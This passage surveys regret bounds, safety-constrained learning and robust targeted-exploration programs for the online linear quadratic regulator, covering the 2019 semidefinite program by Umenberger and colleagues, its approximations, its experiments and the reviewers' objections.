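Simchowitz and Foster (2020) prove in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* that, in general, no algorithm can achieve regret of order log T. Some researchers had expected that a cleverer algorithm could, because the loss is quadratic.

Their argument uses plants that are indistinguishable in ordinary operation. In the scalar case, these have a = 1.2 + d and b = 1 + d, and their best gain differs from −1 by about d/6. To tell two such plants apart, the learner has to deviate from u = −x enough that the squared deviations add up to about 1/d². If it deviates less, it will use the wrong gain on at least one of the plants and incur regret proportional to d²T. When d² is of order 1/√T, both alternatives result in regret of about √T, so the learner cannot do better than that order. With several states and inputs, the indistinguishable plants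 have the form (A − DK, B + D), where K is the optimal gain and D is any small matrix with the dimensions of B.

The same calculation gives the dependence on the number of states n and inputs m. Noise on m inputs adds about m s² to the regret per step. It has to reveal nm parameters, so their total squared error is about nm/(s²T). Balancing the two gives s² of order √(n/T) and regret of order √(m²nT). The other n² directions in parameter space need no added noise, because the plant's own disturbances reveal them, and they contribute only about n² log T to the regret. Simchowitz and Foster's algorithm uses this information by re-estimating the model after every epoch, with each epoch twice as long as the last. The earlier bound from Mania and colleagues was of order √((n+m)³T). For a plant with 100 states and 2 inputs, the newer bound is about 50 times smaller, ignoring constants.

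The lower bound requires that the optimal closed loop not cancel the state completely. In the scalar plant, setting R = 0 removes the penalty on control effort, so the best gain is −a/b and the closed-loop factor is zero. All plants that behave the same under that gain also have it as their best gain, so the learner doesn't need to distinguish them. This is why minimum-variance control can find its optimum without added excitation.

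### What "naive exploration is optimal" leaves open

Simchowitz and Foster's result concerns the order of growth of regret in T, n and m. It compares algorithms by their regret on the hardest plant in a small neighbourhood of a given plant, and the neighbourhood shrinks as T grows. No algorithm can have a better growth rate on all of these plants.

The bounds only loosely constrain the constant multiplying √T. In the scalar plant, P = 5 when costs are scaled so that R = 1, as the theorem requires. The upper bound contains the factor P^(11/2), and the lower bound contains 1/P² and another small factor, so their multipliers of √T differ more than a hundred-million-fold, ignoring universal constants. A method that cut the regret to a tenth would contradict neither bound, and directed inputs can lower the constant for a particular plant.

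The condition for certainty equivalence is just as conservative. The bound on its loss applies when the errors in A and B are below 1/(54P⁵), which is about six millionths here. The corresponding limit for the robust design of Dean and colleagues is 0.08. But calculating the gains directly shows that certainty equivalence stabilizes this plant even when a and b are both wrong by 0.3, whatever the signs of the errors. These theorems establish rates, but an engineer could not use them to decide how much noise to add or when to trust a model.

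They also concern long runs in which learning never stops. An engineer who has a fixed budget for one experiment and must then deliver a single controller will care more about the constant than about the growth rate. Targeted exploration is most likely to help in that situation.

### Starting without a stabilizing controller

All of these algorithms start with a controller that stabilizes the plant. Dean and colleagues do not consider this requirement restrictive, because an offline procedure can find such a controller and, in practice, the algorithm could start with random inputs alone. In *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, Chen and Hazan (2020) calculate how much performance a learner loses by starting without such a controller when it has only one continuous run, without resets or a simulator.

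The number L summarizes the difficulty of a plant by combining the numbers of states and inputs, the size of A and B, and a measure of how hard the plant is to steer. For every algorithm, including randomized ones, there is a plant on which regret is at least exponential in L, even without disturbances. In the plants constructed to prove this, the state grows exponentially before the learner has enough data to control it. As a rough illustration, if deviations double at every step and the learner needs 30 steps to identify a plant with 30 states, a deviation of 1 grows to about a billion in that time.

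Chen and Hazan also give an efficient algorithm that nearly matches the bound. It injects very large inputs to overcome the disturbances, uses a semidefinite program to find a stabilizing controller, lets the state decay to a moderate size, and then begins ordinary learning. For quadratic costs, its regret is at most about 2^(O(L log L)) + √T, with further constants that depend on the plant. The first term doesn't grow with T, so the algorithm formally has the optimal rate. But if that term were 2³⁰, √T would not exceed it until T passed 10¹⁸.

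The two views are compatible, because Dean and colleagues' offline procedure assumes that the engineer can run experiments separately from the main task. *Finite Sample Analyses for Continuous-time Linear Systems* (Zhou, Li and Zhang, 2025) uses the same distinction for continuous-time plants. A single run of length T gives an error of order 1/√T if a stabilizing controller is known. Otherwise, the paper uses N independent short runs, which give an error of order 1/√N.

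Zhou and colleagues reach √T regret in continuous time with a number of measurements proportional to T. Earlier methods approximated the differential equation with small linear steps, so they had to sample more often as T grew to limit the approximation error. Zhou and colleagues instead estimate the exact change over a fixed interval and recover A with a matrix logarithm. They also prove that sampling faster cannot improve the 1/√T rate, so a faster sensor cannot shorten the risky period indefinitely.

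### Poor performance that a regret bound permits

The regret rate can be optimal even when the start-up regret is exponential, because the bound limits total regret but not when the losses occur. Suppose the regret over a million steps is 1,000. Spread evenly, that is 0.001 per step, which nobody would notice. But in the scalar plant, an excursion to state x adds about 1.32x² to the regret, including the recovery, so a single excursion to 27 could also account for the same total. The state's standard deviation is about 1 in normal operation, and the machine described earlier hits a wall at 3.

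The excursions need not stop either. If a controller let the state jump to 10 at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it would make √T jumps in T steps. Each jump would add about 132 to the regret, for a total of about 132√T. This controller would have the optimal rate even though its jumps would continue forever, less and less often.

### Limits that apply at every step

To rule out such behaviour, the designer has to impose a limit at every step. Earlier algorithms that did this in several dimensions had regret of order T^(2/3) and required bounded disturbances. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Schiffer and Janson, 2025) achieves √T regret for plants with one state and one input. It requires the expected next state, ax + bu, to stay within a fixed interval at every step, with a probability that approaches 1 as T grows. The constraint applies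 to the expectation because Gaussian noise will eventually carry the state itself past any fixed boundary.

The learner starts with a controller that keeps the expected state a small distance inside the interval. For about √T steps, it adds a small random input of either sign, which uses up some of that margin. It then uses certainty equivalence, but changes any input that could take the expected state outside the interval under some model still consistent with the data. The learner is compared with the best truncated linear controller, which uses u = Kx unless that would take the expected next state outside the interval, in which case it chooses the input that puts that state exactly on the boundary.

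A limit that often takes effect helps the learner. Suppose the expected next state in the scalar plant must stay within 0.3 of zero. The input u = −x makes it 0.2x, so the controller has to change the input whenever |x| exceeds 1.5, which happens at about one step in seven. When x is positive, it then applies u = 0.3 − 1.2x. Because these inputs do not lie on the line u = −x, the data determine a and b separately without added noise.

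Schiffer and Janson prove that the model error falls as 1/√T in such cases, instead of the T^(−1/4) typical of an unconstrained learner that minimizes regret. The regret is still of order √T because their bound on the loss of a truncated controller is only linear in the model error. When the limit rarely matters, the problem is close to the unconstrained one and the usual √T argument applies.

Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control*, extend the √T rate to any number of states and inputs, with a different kind of limit. Each constraint has the form α′z ≤ β, where z contains the state and input, and must hold with probability at least 1 − δ at every step. For a Gaussian system with zero mean in its steady state, this is equivalent to a limit on the variance:

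α′Σα ≤ β²/q²,

where Σ is the covariance of z and q is the standard normal quantile at 1 − δ. The inequality is linear in Σ, so it fits into a semidefinite program that chooses the covariance directly and then derives the controller from it. For a wall at 3 and δ = 1%, the state variance must not exceed 1.66. The scalar plant under the gain −1 has a variance of 1.04, which leaves room for exploration noise with a variance of up to 0.6.

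The algorithm first finds the covariance with the lowest cost under optimistic assumptions about the plant. It then mixes this with the covariance of a known safe controller until the result satisfies the constraints under pessimistic assumptions. Because the constraints apply at every step, the actual covariance must always stay close to the planned one, whereas low regret alone would require them to match only on average. The algorithm therefore changes its target covariance gradually and leaves the most recent data out of its estimates.

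The guarantee requires a known linear controller that stabilizes the plant and meets every constraint with some margin, and it applies only once T is large enough. Hutchinson and colleagues leave open whether certainty equivalence would also reach √T under such constraints. The probability δ applies to each step separately, so with δ = 1%, a run of 10,000 steps could cross the boundary about a hundred times without violating the guarantee. That might be acceptable if the boundary is a temperature limit, but not if it is a wall.

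## The 2019 convex program for robust and targeted exploration

Umenberger and colleagues' 2019 method is designed for a run of limited length. It chooses the feedback and the excitation together by solving a semidefinite program that minimizes the worst-case cost of the whole run. The inputs are still linear feedback plus Gaussian noise, as in naive exploration, but the optimization sets the size and direction of the noise. It adds noise only where the calculated reduction in later cost exceeds the immediate increase.

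### The ideal problem

The run has T steps, divided into epochs. In each epoch the controller applies

u(t) = K x(t) + e(t),

where e(t) is Gaussian noise with covariance matrix Σ. A policy is therefore a pair (K, Σ), and the designer has to choose one pair per epoch. Naive exploration is the special case Σ = s²I. A general Σ can excite one input more than another, or move two inputs together. Umenberger and colleagues acknowledge that the best possible policy may not have this form.

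Ideally, the designer would choose the pairs that minimize the expected value of

max [x(t)′Qx(t) + u(t)′Ru(t)], summed over all T steps,

where the maximum at each step covers every model in the credible region at that time. The plant in this problem always behaves like the worst model that the data still allow. The region shrinks as data arrive, and the data depend on the policies, so the problem includes both the caution and the probing of dual control.

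Dynamic programming would again need a grid over the plant's state and the controller's beliefs. For a plant with three states and two inputs, the grid would cover 33 numbers: 3 for the state, 15 for the estimates of A and B, and 15 for the matrix D that describes their uncertainty. With ten values for each number, it would have 10³³ points. Even one state and one input would require six numbers and a million grid points. Umenberger and colleagues avoid the grid by making several approximations that replace the ideal problem with a convex one.

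### Earlier convex bounds for a fixed record

Two of the four researchers, Umenberger and Schön, had already solved a simpler problem in *Learning convex bounds for linear quadratic control policy synthesis* (2018). There they take the data as given and look for a single gain K, with no exploration. Their method draws models from the posterior distribution, discards the least probable ones and any that no controller could stabilize, and minimizes the mean LQR cost over the rest instead of the worst cost.

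For one sampled model (A, B), with noise variance σ², the cost of a gain K is at most σ² tr V for any positive definite matrix V that satisfies

V ≥ (A + BK)′V(A + BK) + Q + K′RK.

This constraint multiplies V by K, so it isn't convex. With a single model, control engineers make it convex by taking V⁻¹ and KV⁻¹ as the unknowns. This fails with many models, because each has its own V and would lead to a different K.

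Umenberger and Schön give two convex upper bounds on the average cost. The first, which they call highly conservative, uses the same V for all sampled models. The second starts from the gain that the first produces and replaces each V⁻¹ with its tangent at the current solution. The tangent never exceeds V⁻¹, so the resulting semidefinite program still gives an upper bound, and the bound equals the true average at the current gain. Minimizing it therefore cannot raise the average cost. Repeating the step usually leads to a local minimum.

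They tested the method on simulated plants with up to 12 states. At that size A and B have 288 entries in total, yet the method used only 100 sampled models. In the median trial, its gain failed to stabilize 0.27% of new models drawn from the 95% region. A worst-case design from Dean and colleagues found no gain in 46% of the trials, but stabilized all the new models in the rest. The first bound always returned a gain that stabilized all of them, but in the tests with three states its gains performed considerably worse. On a physical inverted pendulum, the second bound produced good controllers from too little data for the worst-case designs to have a solution.

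The 2018 method guarantees less than these figures suggest. With finitely many samples, the second bound ensures stability only for the sampled models, while a common V extends the guarantee to all convex combinations of them. The method also gives no reason to explore, because the data have already been collected and adding noise to the input would raise the cost. The 2019 paper imposed its constraints on the whole credible region and replaced V with the covariance of the state and input, which determines both a policy's cost and how informative its data will be.

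### The covariance as the unknown

If a policy (K, Σ) stabilizes a known plant, the state covariance W settles where

W = (A + BK)W(A + BK)′ + BΣB′ + σ²I.

The state and input together then have the covariance

Ξ = [ W  WK′ ; KW  KWK′ + Σ ],

where the semicolon starts a new row of blocks. The average cost per step is tr(QW) + tr(R(KWK′ + Σ)), and the equation for W becomes W = [A B] Ξ [A B]′ + σ²I.

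Umenberger and colleagues relax this equation to an inequality:

W ≥ [A B] Ξ [A B]′ + σ²I.

Any W that satisfies the inequality is at least as large as the actual covariance, so the cost calculated from it is an upper bound on the true cost. For a known plant, minimizing that bound gives the true cost.

The products of K and W still make the problem nonconvex. The remedy is to give them names of their own, Z = WK′ and Y = KWK′ + Σ, and let the solver choose W, Z and Y freely, provided that

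Ξ = [ W  Z ; Z′  Y ] ≥ 0.

The cost is now tr(QW) + tr(RY). Both it and the inequality for W are linear in the unknowns. The policy follows from the solution:

K = Z′W⁻¹ and Σ = Y − Z′W⁻¹Z.

The substitution is exact because W is always invertible, being at least σ²I, and by a standard result on block matrices, Σ is positive semidefinite exactly when Ξ is. With one state and one input, for example, W = 1.5, Z = −1.5 and Y = 1.7 give a gain of −1 and a noise variance of 0.2, which is the part of the input's variance that the feedback does not account for.

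### One constraint for every model in the region

When A and B are unknown, the inequality for W has to hold for every model in the credible region, which consists of all (A, B) with

X′DX ≤ I, where X = [Â − A, B̂ − B]′.

D is the information matrix divided by σ²c. For n states, m inputs and confidence 1 − δ, c is the value that a chi-squared variable with n(n + m) degrees of freedom exceeds with probability δ. At 95% confidence, c is 25.0 for a plant with three states and two inputs.

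The original ellipsoid limits the sum of the eigenvalues of X′DX to 1, whereas the region above limits only the largest eigenvalue. This change allows the constraint to be treated exactly. Deciding whether a matrix inequality holds at every point of a ball is NP-complete in general, even if the matrix depends linearly on the point, according to a published review of *Multivariate Nonnegative Quadratic Mappings* (Luo, Sturm and Zhang, 2003). That paper identified an exception that covers the present case.

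To apply their theorem, write G for the estimated pair [Â B̂], so that [A B] = G − X′. The requirement on W becomes

W − GΞG′ + GΞX + X′ΞG′ − X′ΞX ≥ σ²I for every X with X′DX ≤ I.

By the theorem, this infinite family of inequalities holds exactly when there is a number λ ≥ 0, called a multiplier, for which

M(λ, Ξ, D) = [ W − GΞG′ − (σ² + λ)I  GΞ ; ΞG′  λD − Ξ ] ≥ 0.

It is easy to check that the single inequality is sufficient. Multiplying M by [I X′] on the left and by the transpose of [I X′] on the right gives

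W − [A B] Ξ [A B]′ − σ²I ≥ λ(I − X′DX),

and the right-hand side is positive semidefinite for every model in the region. The harder part of the theorem is the converse, which ensures that the conversion excludes no policy unnecessarily. Umenberger and colleagues write M with a third row of blocks that separates out σ, but the two versions are equivalent.

The lower right block of the constraint requires Ξ ≤ λD, so the controller can let the state and input vary only a little in directions where the data are poor. A larger λ permits more variation, but it also reduces the upper left block, so W has to grow to compensate.

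With the current data, D is a known matrix. The robust controller then comes from one semidefinite program:

minimize tr(QW) + tr(RY) over W, Z, Y and λ, subject to M(λ, Ξ, D) ≥ 0, Ξ ≥ 0 and λ ≥ 0.

The resulting gain stabilizes every model in the region, and the minimum is an upper bound on the gain's average cost under any of those models. Σ is zero in the solution because noise raises the cost and a single-epoch program has no later epoch to benefit from it.

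An implementer can check the constraint using the scalar plant with estimates 1.2 and 1 and D⁻¹ = diag(0.01, 0.09). If the gain is fixed at −1, the smallest feasible W is 1.36, with λ = 0.22, which matches the direct worst-case calculation. If the gain is free, the optimum is −1.2, which makes the estimated closed-loop factor zero. This lowers the worst-case cost from 1.72 to 1.60, but if the estimates are correct, the cost is about 5% higher than with a gain of −1.

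Because D is a matrix, the constraint accounts for which directions are uncertain. Umenberger and Schön (2019), in *Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control*, contrast this with the robust designs of Dean and colleagues, which summarize all uncertainty in one or two numbers. A design based only on the size of the error can't determine which parameters to measure first.

### How planned data enter the program

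Suppose the present epoch is number 1 and lasts T₁ steps. The data collected in it will add the sum of z(t)z(t)′, divided by σ²c, to D, where z(t) again stacks the state and input. In steady state, the expected value of z(t)z(t)′ is the covariance Ξ₁. Umenberger and colleagues therefore predict that epoch j will begin with

Dⱼ = D₁ + (T₁Ξ₁ + … + Tⱼ₋₁Ξⱼ₋₁)/(σ²c).

The prediction is linear in the planned covariances, which are already the unknowns of the program. The constraint for epoch j contains the product λⱼDⱼ, so it is a linear matrix inequality as long as λⱼ is a fixed number. A single semidefinite program can then plan the present epoch and the next h:

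minimize the sum of Tⱼ[tr(QWⱼ) + tr(RYⱼ)] over epochs 1 to h + 1,

subject to M(λⱼ, Ξⱼ, Dⱼ) ≥ 0 and Ξⱼ ≥ 0 for every epoch.

The published program has two slips in this step. Its sum for Dⱼ leaves out the epoch about to begin and includes epoch j, although data from an epoch can only help later epochs. The objective also lacks the weights Tⱼ, which makes no difference when all epochs have the same length.

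Extra noise in the first epoch raises W₁ and Y₁, which increases that epoch's cost. It also increases D in every later epoch, which relaxes the requirement Ξⱼ ≤ λⱼDⱼ and allows lower-cost controllers. The noise is worthwhile only in directions where this requirement limits the controller. The user does not have to specify in advance which parameters matter, because information that does not lower the worst-case cost does not affect the objective. The program can also explore by changing K.

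The scalar plant shows that adding no noise may be the best choice. Suppose the first epoch lasts 100 steps and uses the gain −1.2. Without noise, the predicted worst-case cost afterwards falls from 1.60 to 1.43, because ordinary feedback already reveals the combination of a and b that matters most under that gain. Noise of variance 0.1 would raise the worst-case cost of the first epoch from 1.60 to 1.90 and lower the later cost by only another 0.01. It would reduce the total worst-case cost only if the later phase lasted more than about 3,000 steps.

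*Learning robust LQ-controllers using application oriented exploration*, a companion paper by the same four researchers, minimizes the worst-case cost after a single exploration phase, subject to a budget for the worst-case cost of exploration. It keeps Σ as a separate unknown, so the predicted information contains the nonlinear term Z′W⁻¹Z. To restore convexity, it replaces this term with a linear lower bound that is exact only if the exploring gain equals one chosen beforehand. The program above needs no such bound because it treats Y, which contains the nonlinear term, as an unknown.

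### The algorithm

The multipliers remain to be chosen. If both λⱼ and Dⱼ were unknowns, their product would make the program nonconvex, so Umenberger and colleagues take the multipliers from a plan without exploration. At the start of each epoch, the method runs as follows:

1. Fit A and B to all the data by least squares, and calculate D from the information matrix.
2. Solve the program for a single epoch to find a robust gain without noise.
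3. Plan to keep that gain throughout, and calculate its worst-case cost in each planned epoch. The policy is fixed, so this can be done one epoch at a time, adding the predicted data to D after each. Save the multipliers.
4. Solve the program for all planned epochs with these multipliers.
5. Recover K and Σ for the present epoch from Ξ₁, and discard the plans for the later epochs.
6. Apply the policy until the epoch ends, then start again with the enlarged record.

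The program in step 4 has a solution whenever step 3 succeeds, because the unchanging policy satisfies all its constraints. The repeated planning follows the pattern of model predictive control.

The constraint on the current policy uses the D calculated from actual data. Errors in the predicted information can therefore make the excitation too weak, too strong or badly directed, but they do not invalidate that policy's stability guarantee. If the program has no solution at the start of a later epoch, the engineer can keep the previous policy, which still has the guarantee based on the earlier region.

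The guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ for each epoch separately, not for the whole run. With δ = 5% and ten epochs, the probability that at least one region misses the true plant could be as high as 50%, though it is probably much lower because successive regions share most of their data and tend to be wrong together. *Robust application-oriented exploration in LQ control* (2019), a slide presentation by the same group, defines robust exploration as exploration that "does not destabilize the system or cause failure". With the stated probability, the program avoids destabilizing the system, but it avoids causing failure only if failure means a high average cost.

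### Computational cost

The program for a single epoch has

p = n(n + 1)/2 + m(m + 1)/2 + nm + 1

unknown numbers, and the published version of M has q = 3n + m rows. Umenberger and colleagues give the solution time as proportional to the largest of p³, pq³ and p²q². For three states and two inputs, p is 16 and q is 11. For a plant ten times as large, with 30 states and 20 inputs, p is 1,276 and q is 110, and the calculation takes about 640,000 times as long. The time grows roughly as the sixth power of the size of the plant.

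They estimate that planning h epochs takes about h times as long as planning one. The estimate is rough because the constraint for each later epoch contains the unknowns of all earlier ones. Ferizbegovic and colleagues report that their related programs, run on a standard laptop for plants with three states and two inputs, took about 0.05 seconds to find a robust controller and about 2.5 seconds to plan an exploration phase.

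An anonymous conference reviewer objected that Umenberger and colleagues had dismissed dynamic programming as intractable without comparing the two methods, even though semidefinite programs also become slow as dimensions increase. The criticism is fair for large plants. For three states and two inputs, however, the semidefinite program takes a few seconds to solve, while dynamic programming would need a grid of 10³³ points. The policy also changes only between epochs, so the solver need not keep up with the plant's sampling rate, as long as the engineer can leave the old policy running until the solver finishes.

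### The approximations and their direction

Some of the differences between the program and the ideal problem make the calculated cost too high, which is safe but can lead to overcautious control. Others can make it too low.

| Approximation | Effect on the calculation |
|---|---|
| The region limits only the largest eigenvalue of X′DX | Overstates the worst-case cost; exact for one state |
| One matrix W has to satisfy the inequality for all models | Overstates the worst-case cost; exact for one state |
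| The region changes only between epochs | Overstates the uncertainty within an epoch |
| The steady-state cost stands in for the cost of a finite epoch | Can err either way |
| Future estimates of A and B equal today's | Can err either way |
| The multipliers come from a plan without exploration | Overstates the cost of plans that explore |
| Worst-case covariances predict the future data | Tends to overstate the information, and so to understate later costs |

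The second row is easy to overlook. With several states, two models can produce covariances of which neither is larger than the other, and W has to bound both. The paper proves only that the calculated cost is never below the true worst case, although a poster by Umenberger and colleagues describes the program as an exact formulation of worst-case LQR. The exact step is the conversion of the infinite family of inequalities into one. An advantage of using a common W is that the bound also holds if A and B change from step to step on a fixed schedule, as long as they stay inside the region.

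The steady-state approximation is good when an epoch lasts much longer than the plant takes to settle. If the plant starts at rest, its covariance rises towards the steady-state value, so the calculated cost is too high. After an epoch with strong excitation, the plant starts the next with more variance than the new policy would produce, so the actual cost can exceed the calculated cost. Iannelli, Khosravi and Smith (2019), in *Structured exploration in the finite horizon linear quadratic dual control problem*, argue that such transients are essential in a short run because they affect how long exploration remains worthwhile.

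Freezing the estimates removes the most familiar reason to explore, which is to correct Â and B̂ and then use a better gain. Under the posterior distribution, the current estimates are the mean of the future ones, but the cost is not linear in the estimates, so the average cost could be higher or lower than the planned cost. Calculating the average cost would require difficult integrals and make the program nonconvex. With frozen estimates, exploring could not lower the planned cost of a certainty-equivalent design, which depends only on the estimates. It can still lower the planned cost of the worst-case design, because a smaller region lowers the worst case even if its centre doesn't move.

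The fixed multipliers bias the program toward plans similar to the one without exploration. The program might need different multipliers to account for the full benefit of a plan with much more excitation, so it may explore less than it should. In other versions of the method, Ferizbegovic and colleagues solve their program for 20 values of the multiplier and keep the best result, and Iannelli and colleagues search over a single value that they use at all time steps. Both approaches take longer because each trial value requires solving another semidefinite program.

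### Why the program cannot guarantee what it will learn

A plant whose state varies more has a higher control cost, but its data are also more informative. A cautious prediction of the cost should therefore use the largest covariance that the region allows, and a cautious prediction of the information should use the smallest. The program uses the same bound W for both, so its cost prediction is cautious, but it usually overestimates how much information a policy will yield.

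The error grows with the designer's uncertainty. In the scalar plant, suppose the entry of D⁻¹ for b is 0.6 instead of 0.09. The robust gain is still −1.2, but the worst-case variance of the state is now 7.9, while the actual variance is only 1 if the estimates are correct. In that case, the program overestimates the information from ordinary feedback by a factor of nearly eight. This factor grows without limit as the entry approaches 0.69, beyond which no fixed gain is safe for the whole region.

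Ferizbegovic and colleagues explain that the prediction should err toward underestimating D. Increasing D enlarges the set of controllers that satisfy the constraints, so an overestimate admits controllers that the real data may not justify. They therefore use a lower bound for their nonlinear term, but they replace the unknown state covariance with its worst-case value, which reintroduces the problem.

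The inequality for W introduces another error. If a covariance Ξ satisfies the constraint for the present epoch, so does any larger multiple of it, with λ scaled up in proportion. In a program for one epoch, the cost rules this out. When later epochs are included, the larger Ξ also counts as additional information, so the solver may return it despite the extra cost. If the original plan contained no noise, the scaled plan has the same K and still no noise, so the controller would behave as before and gather no additional information. An implementer can detect this by comparing W with the covariance that the recovered policy would produce on the estimated plant.

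An overestimate can lead to too little exploration as well as too much. If the program predicts that ordinary feedback will provide a lot of information, it may add too little noise, and the next epoch then begins with a larger region than planned. The designer discovers this only after the epoch, when step 1 recalculates D, and can then plan again. An engineer with only one chance to experiment would need to know in advance how accurate the resulting model will be.

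Venkatasubramanian and colleagues make the same criticism of this family of methods. They say that the methods seem to work well in numerical tests, but that predicting the data from the worst-case covariance doesn't guarantee excitation, and that the planning doesn't account for how the estimates will shift. To get a guarantee before the experiment starts, they replace the random noise with sinusoids and derive a lower bound on the information these inputs will supply.

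## How the 2019 program performed, and two revisions of it

Umenberger and colleagues compared the program with simpler methods, first on a simulated plant and then on a laboratory servo, because theory does not settle whether its exploration is worth the cost. Some of the program's approximations overstate the cost, and others overstate what it will learn.

### A simulated plant with one weak input

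The simulated plant has three states and two inputs. Without control, one of its modes grows by 10% per step. The first input moves only the second state, with a gain of 0.1. The second input acts on the other two states with gains of 1 and 2, and its weight in the cost function is ten times that of the first input.

The initial data came from 500 separate runs of six steps each, with random inputs of variance 1. The unstable mode grows by a factor of only about 1.8 in six steps. These data determine each input gain to within about 0.05, according to the formula for the credible region. That is precise enough for gains of 1 and 2, but this margin is half the weak input's gain.

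Each trial then lasted 1,000 steps, divided into ten epochs of 100. Umenberger and colleagues ran 100 trials with three methods:

- The targeted program plans ten epochs ahead and chooses feedback and noise together.
- The cautious policy minimizes the worst-case cost of the current epoch and adds no noise.
- The greedy policy uses the cautious controller and adds as much noise as it can without exceeding the targeted program's worst-case cost for the current epoch.

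The targeted program had the lowest total cost on the true plant and the lowest worst-case total cost, whether the worst case was calculated from the data actually collected or from predicted data. The result on the true plant is the most informative, because the program is designed to minimize an approximation of the worst-case cost.

In the first few epochs the cautious policy often had a lower cost than the targeted program, because excitation added to the targeted program's cost. By the last epochs the targeted program had the lower cost, and it outperformed the greedy policy throughout. A poster by Umenberger and colleagues shows the cost per epoch on the true plant on a scale from 200 to 1,800, the total on a scale from 3,000 to 9,000, and the worst-case total, based on the actual data, on a scale from 8,000 to 20,000. These ranges suggest that the guaranteed cost was typically more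 than twice the actual cost.

### More information at a higher cost

The greedy policy collected more information than the targeted program but still had a higher cost. Umenberger and colleagues measure information by the smallest eigenvalue of D, which describes how precisely the data determine the model in its least-known direction. The values in their plots range from about 120 to 320, which limit the error in that direction to 0.09 and 0.06 respectively. The greedy policy's higher cost suggests that knowing the model precisely is more useful in some directions than in others.

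In the scalar plant, an experiment that gives more information, as measured by the smallest eigenvalue of D, can lead to a worse result. Under the gain −1, only the error in a − b affects the closed loop. Suppose a targeted experiment leaves a − b uncertain by 0.14 and a + b by 0.42, while a general experiment leaves both uncertain by 0.28. The smallest eigenvalue of D is 11 after the targeted experiment and 25 after the general one, but the worst-case state variance is also higher after the general experiment, at 1.30 compared with 1.13.

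The simulation is consistent with this explanation but doesn't isolate its effect. The greedy policy can add noise in every epoch, so part of its extra cost may come from the noise itself. To measure how much the information improved control, an experimenter has to stop exploring, redesign the controllers and compare them.

### A sister method with an exploration budget

Ferizbegovic and colleagues ran that comparison with their companion method, which limits the worst-case cost per step of a single exploration phase. The 2019 program has no such limit, because its objective adds the cost of exploration to the cost of later control.

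The companion method also uses a different error bound, which needs no prior distribution but requires independent samples. Where the 2019 region has the constant c, this bound has

(√(n + m) + √n + √(2 log(1/δ)))².

For three states and two inputs at 95% confidence, this is 41.2, while c is 25.0. Successive states within a run depend on each other, so the engineer keeps only the last transition of each short run, or takes widely spaced samples from a long one. With 500 short runs like those above, the bound determines the input gains to within 0.14 instead of 0.05. Ferizbegovic and colleagues note that users can substitute a tighter bound, since the program accepts any region of the same shape.

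In the simulations, exploration lasted 1,000 steps and the budget was 20% above the worst-case cost of the cautious policy. A greedy alternative kept the cautious feedback and added noise until it reached the same budget. After the redesign, the targeted method had a significantly lower worst-case cost, even though the greedy data again gave more precise estimates in the least-known direction. Neither redesigned controller explored, so the difference came only from the information gathered during exploration.

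However, Ferizbegovic and colleagues calculated those worst-case costs from predicted data. When they applied the redesigned controllers to the true plant, the costs were comparable, so targeting had improved the guarantee without noticeably improving control of that plant.

During exploration, the targeted method's cost on the true plant was significantly lower than the greedy method's, although both had the same worst-case budget. This may be because the targeted method explores by changing the feedback gain as well as adding noise. A changed gain may lead to a high cost only under unfavourable models, whereas noise raises the cost under every model.

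Ferizbegovic and colleagues also tested their robust controller without exploration, on 100 random plants scaled to be slightly unstable. It had lower control costs, both on the true plants and in the worst case, than an earlier robust design by Dean and colleagues that uses only the size of the errors in A and B. Knowing which directions are uncertain is therefore useful even when no exploration is planned.

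### The servo test

For the hardware test, Umenberger and colleagues connected a physical servo, a small motor with a position sensor, to a simulated linear system with five states. The combined system had seven states and two inputs, which gave it 63 unknown parameters. The simulated part was unstable. Its largest eigenvalue had magnitude 1.53, so at the sampling rate of 500 Hz an uncorrected deviation would grow tenfold in about 11 milliseconds. A controller chosen beforehand kept the system stable for the half second it took to collect the first 250 data points.

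The targeted program and the greedy policy then each controlled the system for 1,250 steps, or 2.5 seconds, in five epochs. Over five trials, the targeted program performed significantly better, both in total and by epoch. The poster's scale for the total cost runs from 0.054 to 0.066, so the targeted program's total cost was probably less than a fifth lower.

The test did not include the cautious policy, so it shows that targeted exploration was better than greedy noise, but not that exploring was better than not exploring. The test was more realistic than the theory in one respect. The theory assumes that the controller measures every state, but the servo's sensor measured only position, so the controller had to estimate the velocity with a filter.

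### The reviewers' objections

Three anonymous reviewers assessed the paper by Umenberger and colleagues before publication. One was almost entirely positive. The other two liked the method but wanted better evidence for it.

The reviewer objected that outliers, trials in which the targeted program had an unusually high cost, were odd for a method that is supposed to deliver robust solutions. The researchers replied that all the methods had been robust, but that an unlucky set of data could make the worst-case cost quite bad. This is consistent with the guarantee, which limits the average cost to the calculated worst case but does not ensure that this worst case is low.

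The same reviewer asked for running times and for comparisons with established methods. The researchers ran two more methods. The targeted program performed better than the robust adaptive algorithm of Dean and colleagues, but Thompson sampling, which designs each controller for a plausible model drawn at random, had the lowest cost on the true plant whenever its policy was stable.

But its worst-case cost was infinite in 99% of trials in the first epoch, 54% in the second and 8% in the third. In those trials the credible region still contained plants that the policy would destabilize. On the servo system, Thompson sampling failed to stabilize the plant at all. An engineer who can tolerate a failed run may therefore do better without the robust design, but one with a single machine probably can't take that risk.

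Another reviewer called the hardware test artificial because the simulated part made it less realistic and nothing about the servo seemed dangerous or expensive enough to need robust control. The reviewer suggested robot arms, walking robots or at least a simulated task with obstacles and traps. The researchers replied that they had added the simulated part to make the problem larger and had chosen a servo because a linear model describes it reasonably well. They also tried a simulated inverted pendulum, which is nonlinear. The performance was reasonable, but the results were harder to interpret.

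NeurIPS (2019), the machine learning conference that published the paper, expected the final version to include the new experiments and running times. One reviewer had raised the paper's score on that condition, but wondered why the reply had not given the running times. The published abstract by Umenberger and colleagues mentions only the numerical simulations and the servo, so the evidence for the method still comes mainly from those tests.

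### Optimizing for the most likely model

Thompson sampling's low control cost in stable trials shows that worst-case protection sacrifices some performance. Umenberger and Schön, who call worst-case methods conservative in practice, kept the protection against instability but changed the objective.

Their method divides a run of T steps into an exploration phase of Tₑ steps and a second phase with a redesigned controller. If J₁ and J₂ are the average costs of the two controllers on the estimated model, the program is to

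minimize Tₑ J₁ + (T − Tₑ) J₂,

subject to the condition that each controller stabilizes every model in the credible region for its phase. The estimated model determines the cost, as in certainty equivalence, and the credible region matters only for stability.

To check stability, the method treats a model error as an extra feedback loop around the planned response, as Dean and colleagues do. Let Φₓ and Φᵤ be the responses of the states and inputs to disturbances on the estimated plant. The extra loop is then

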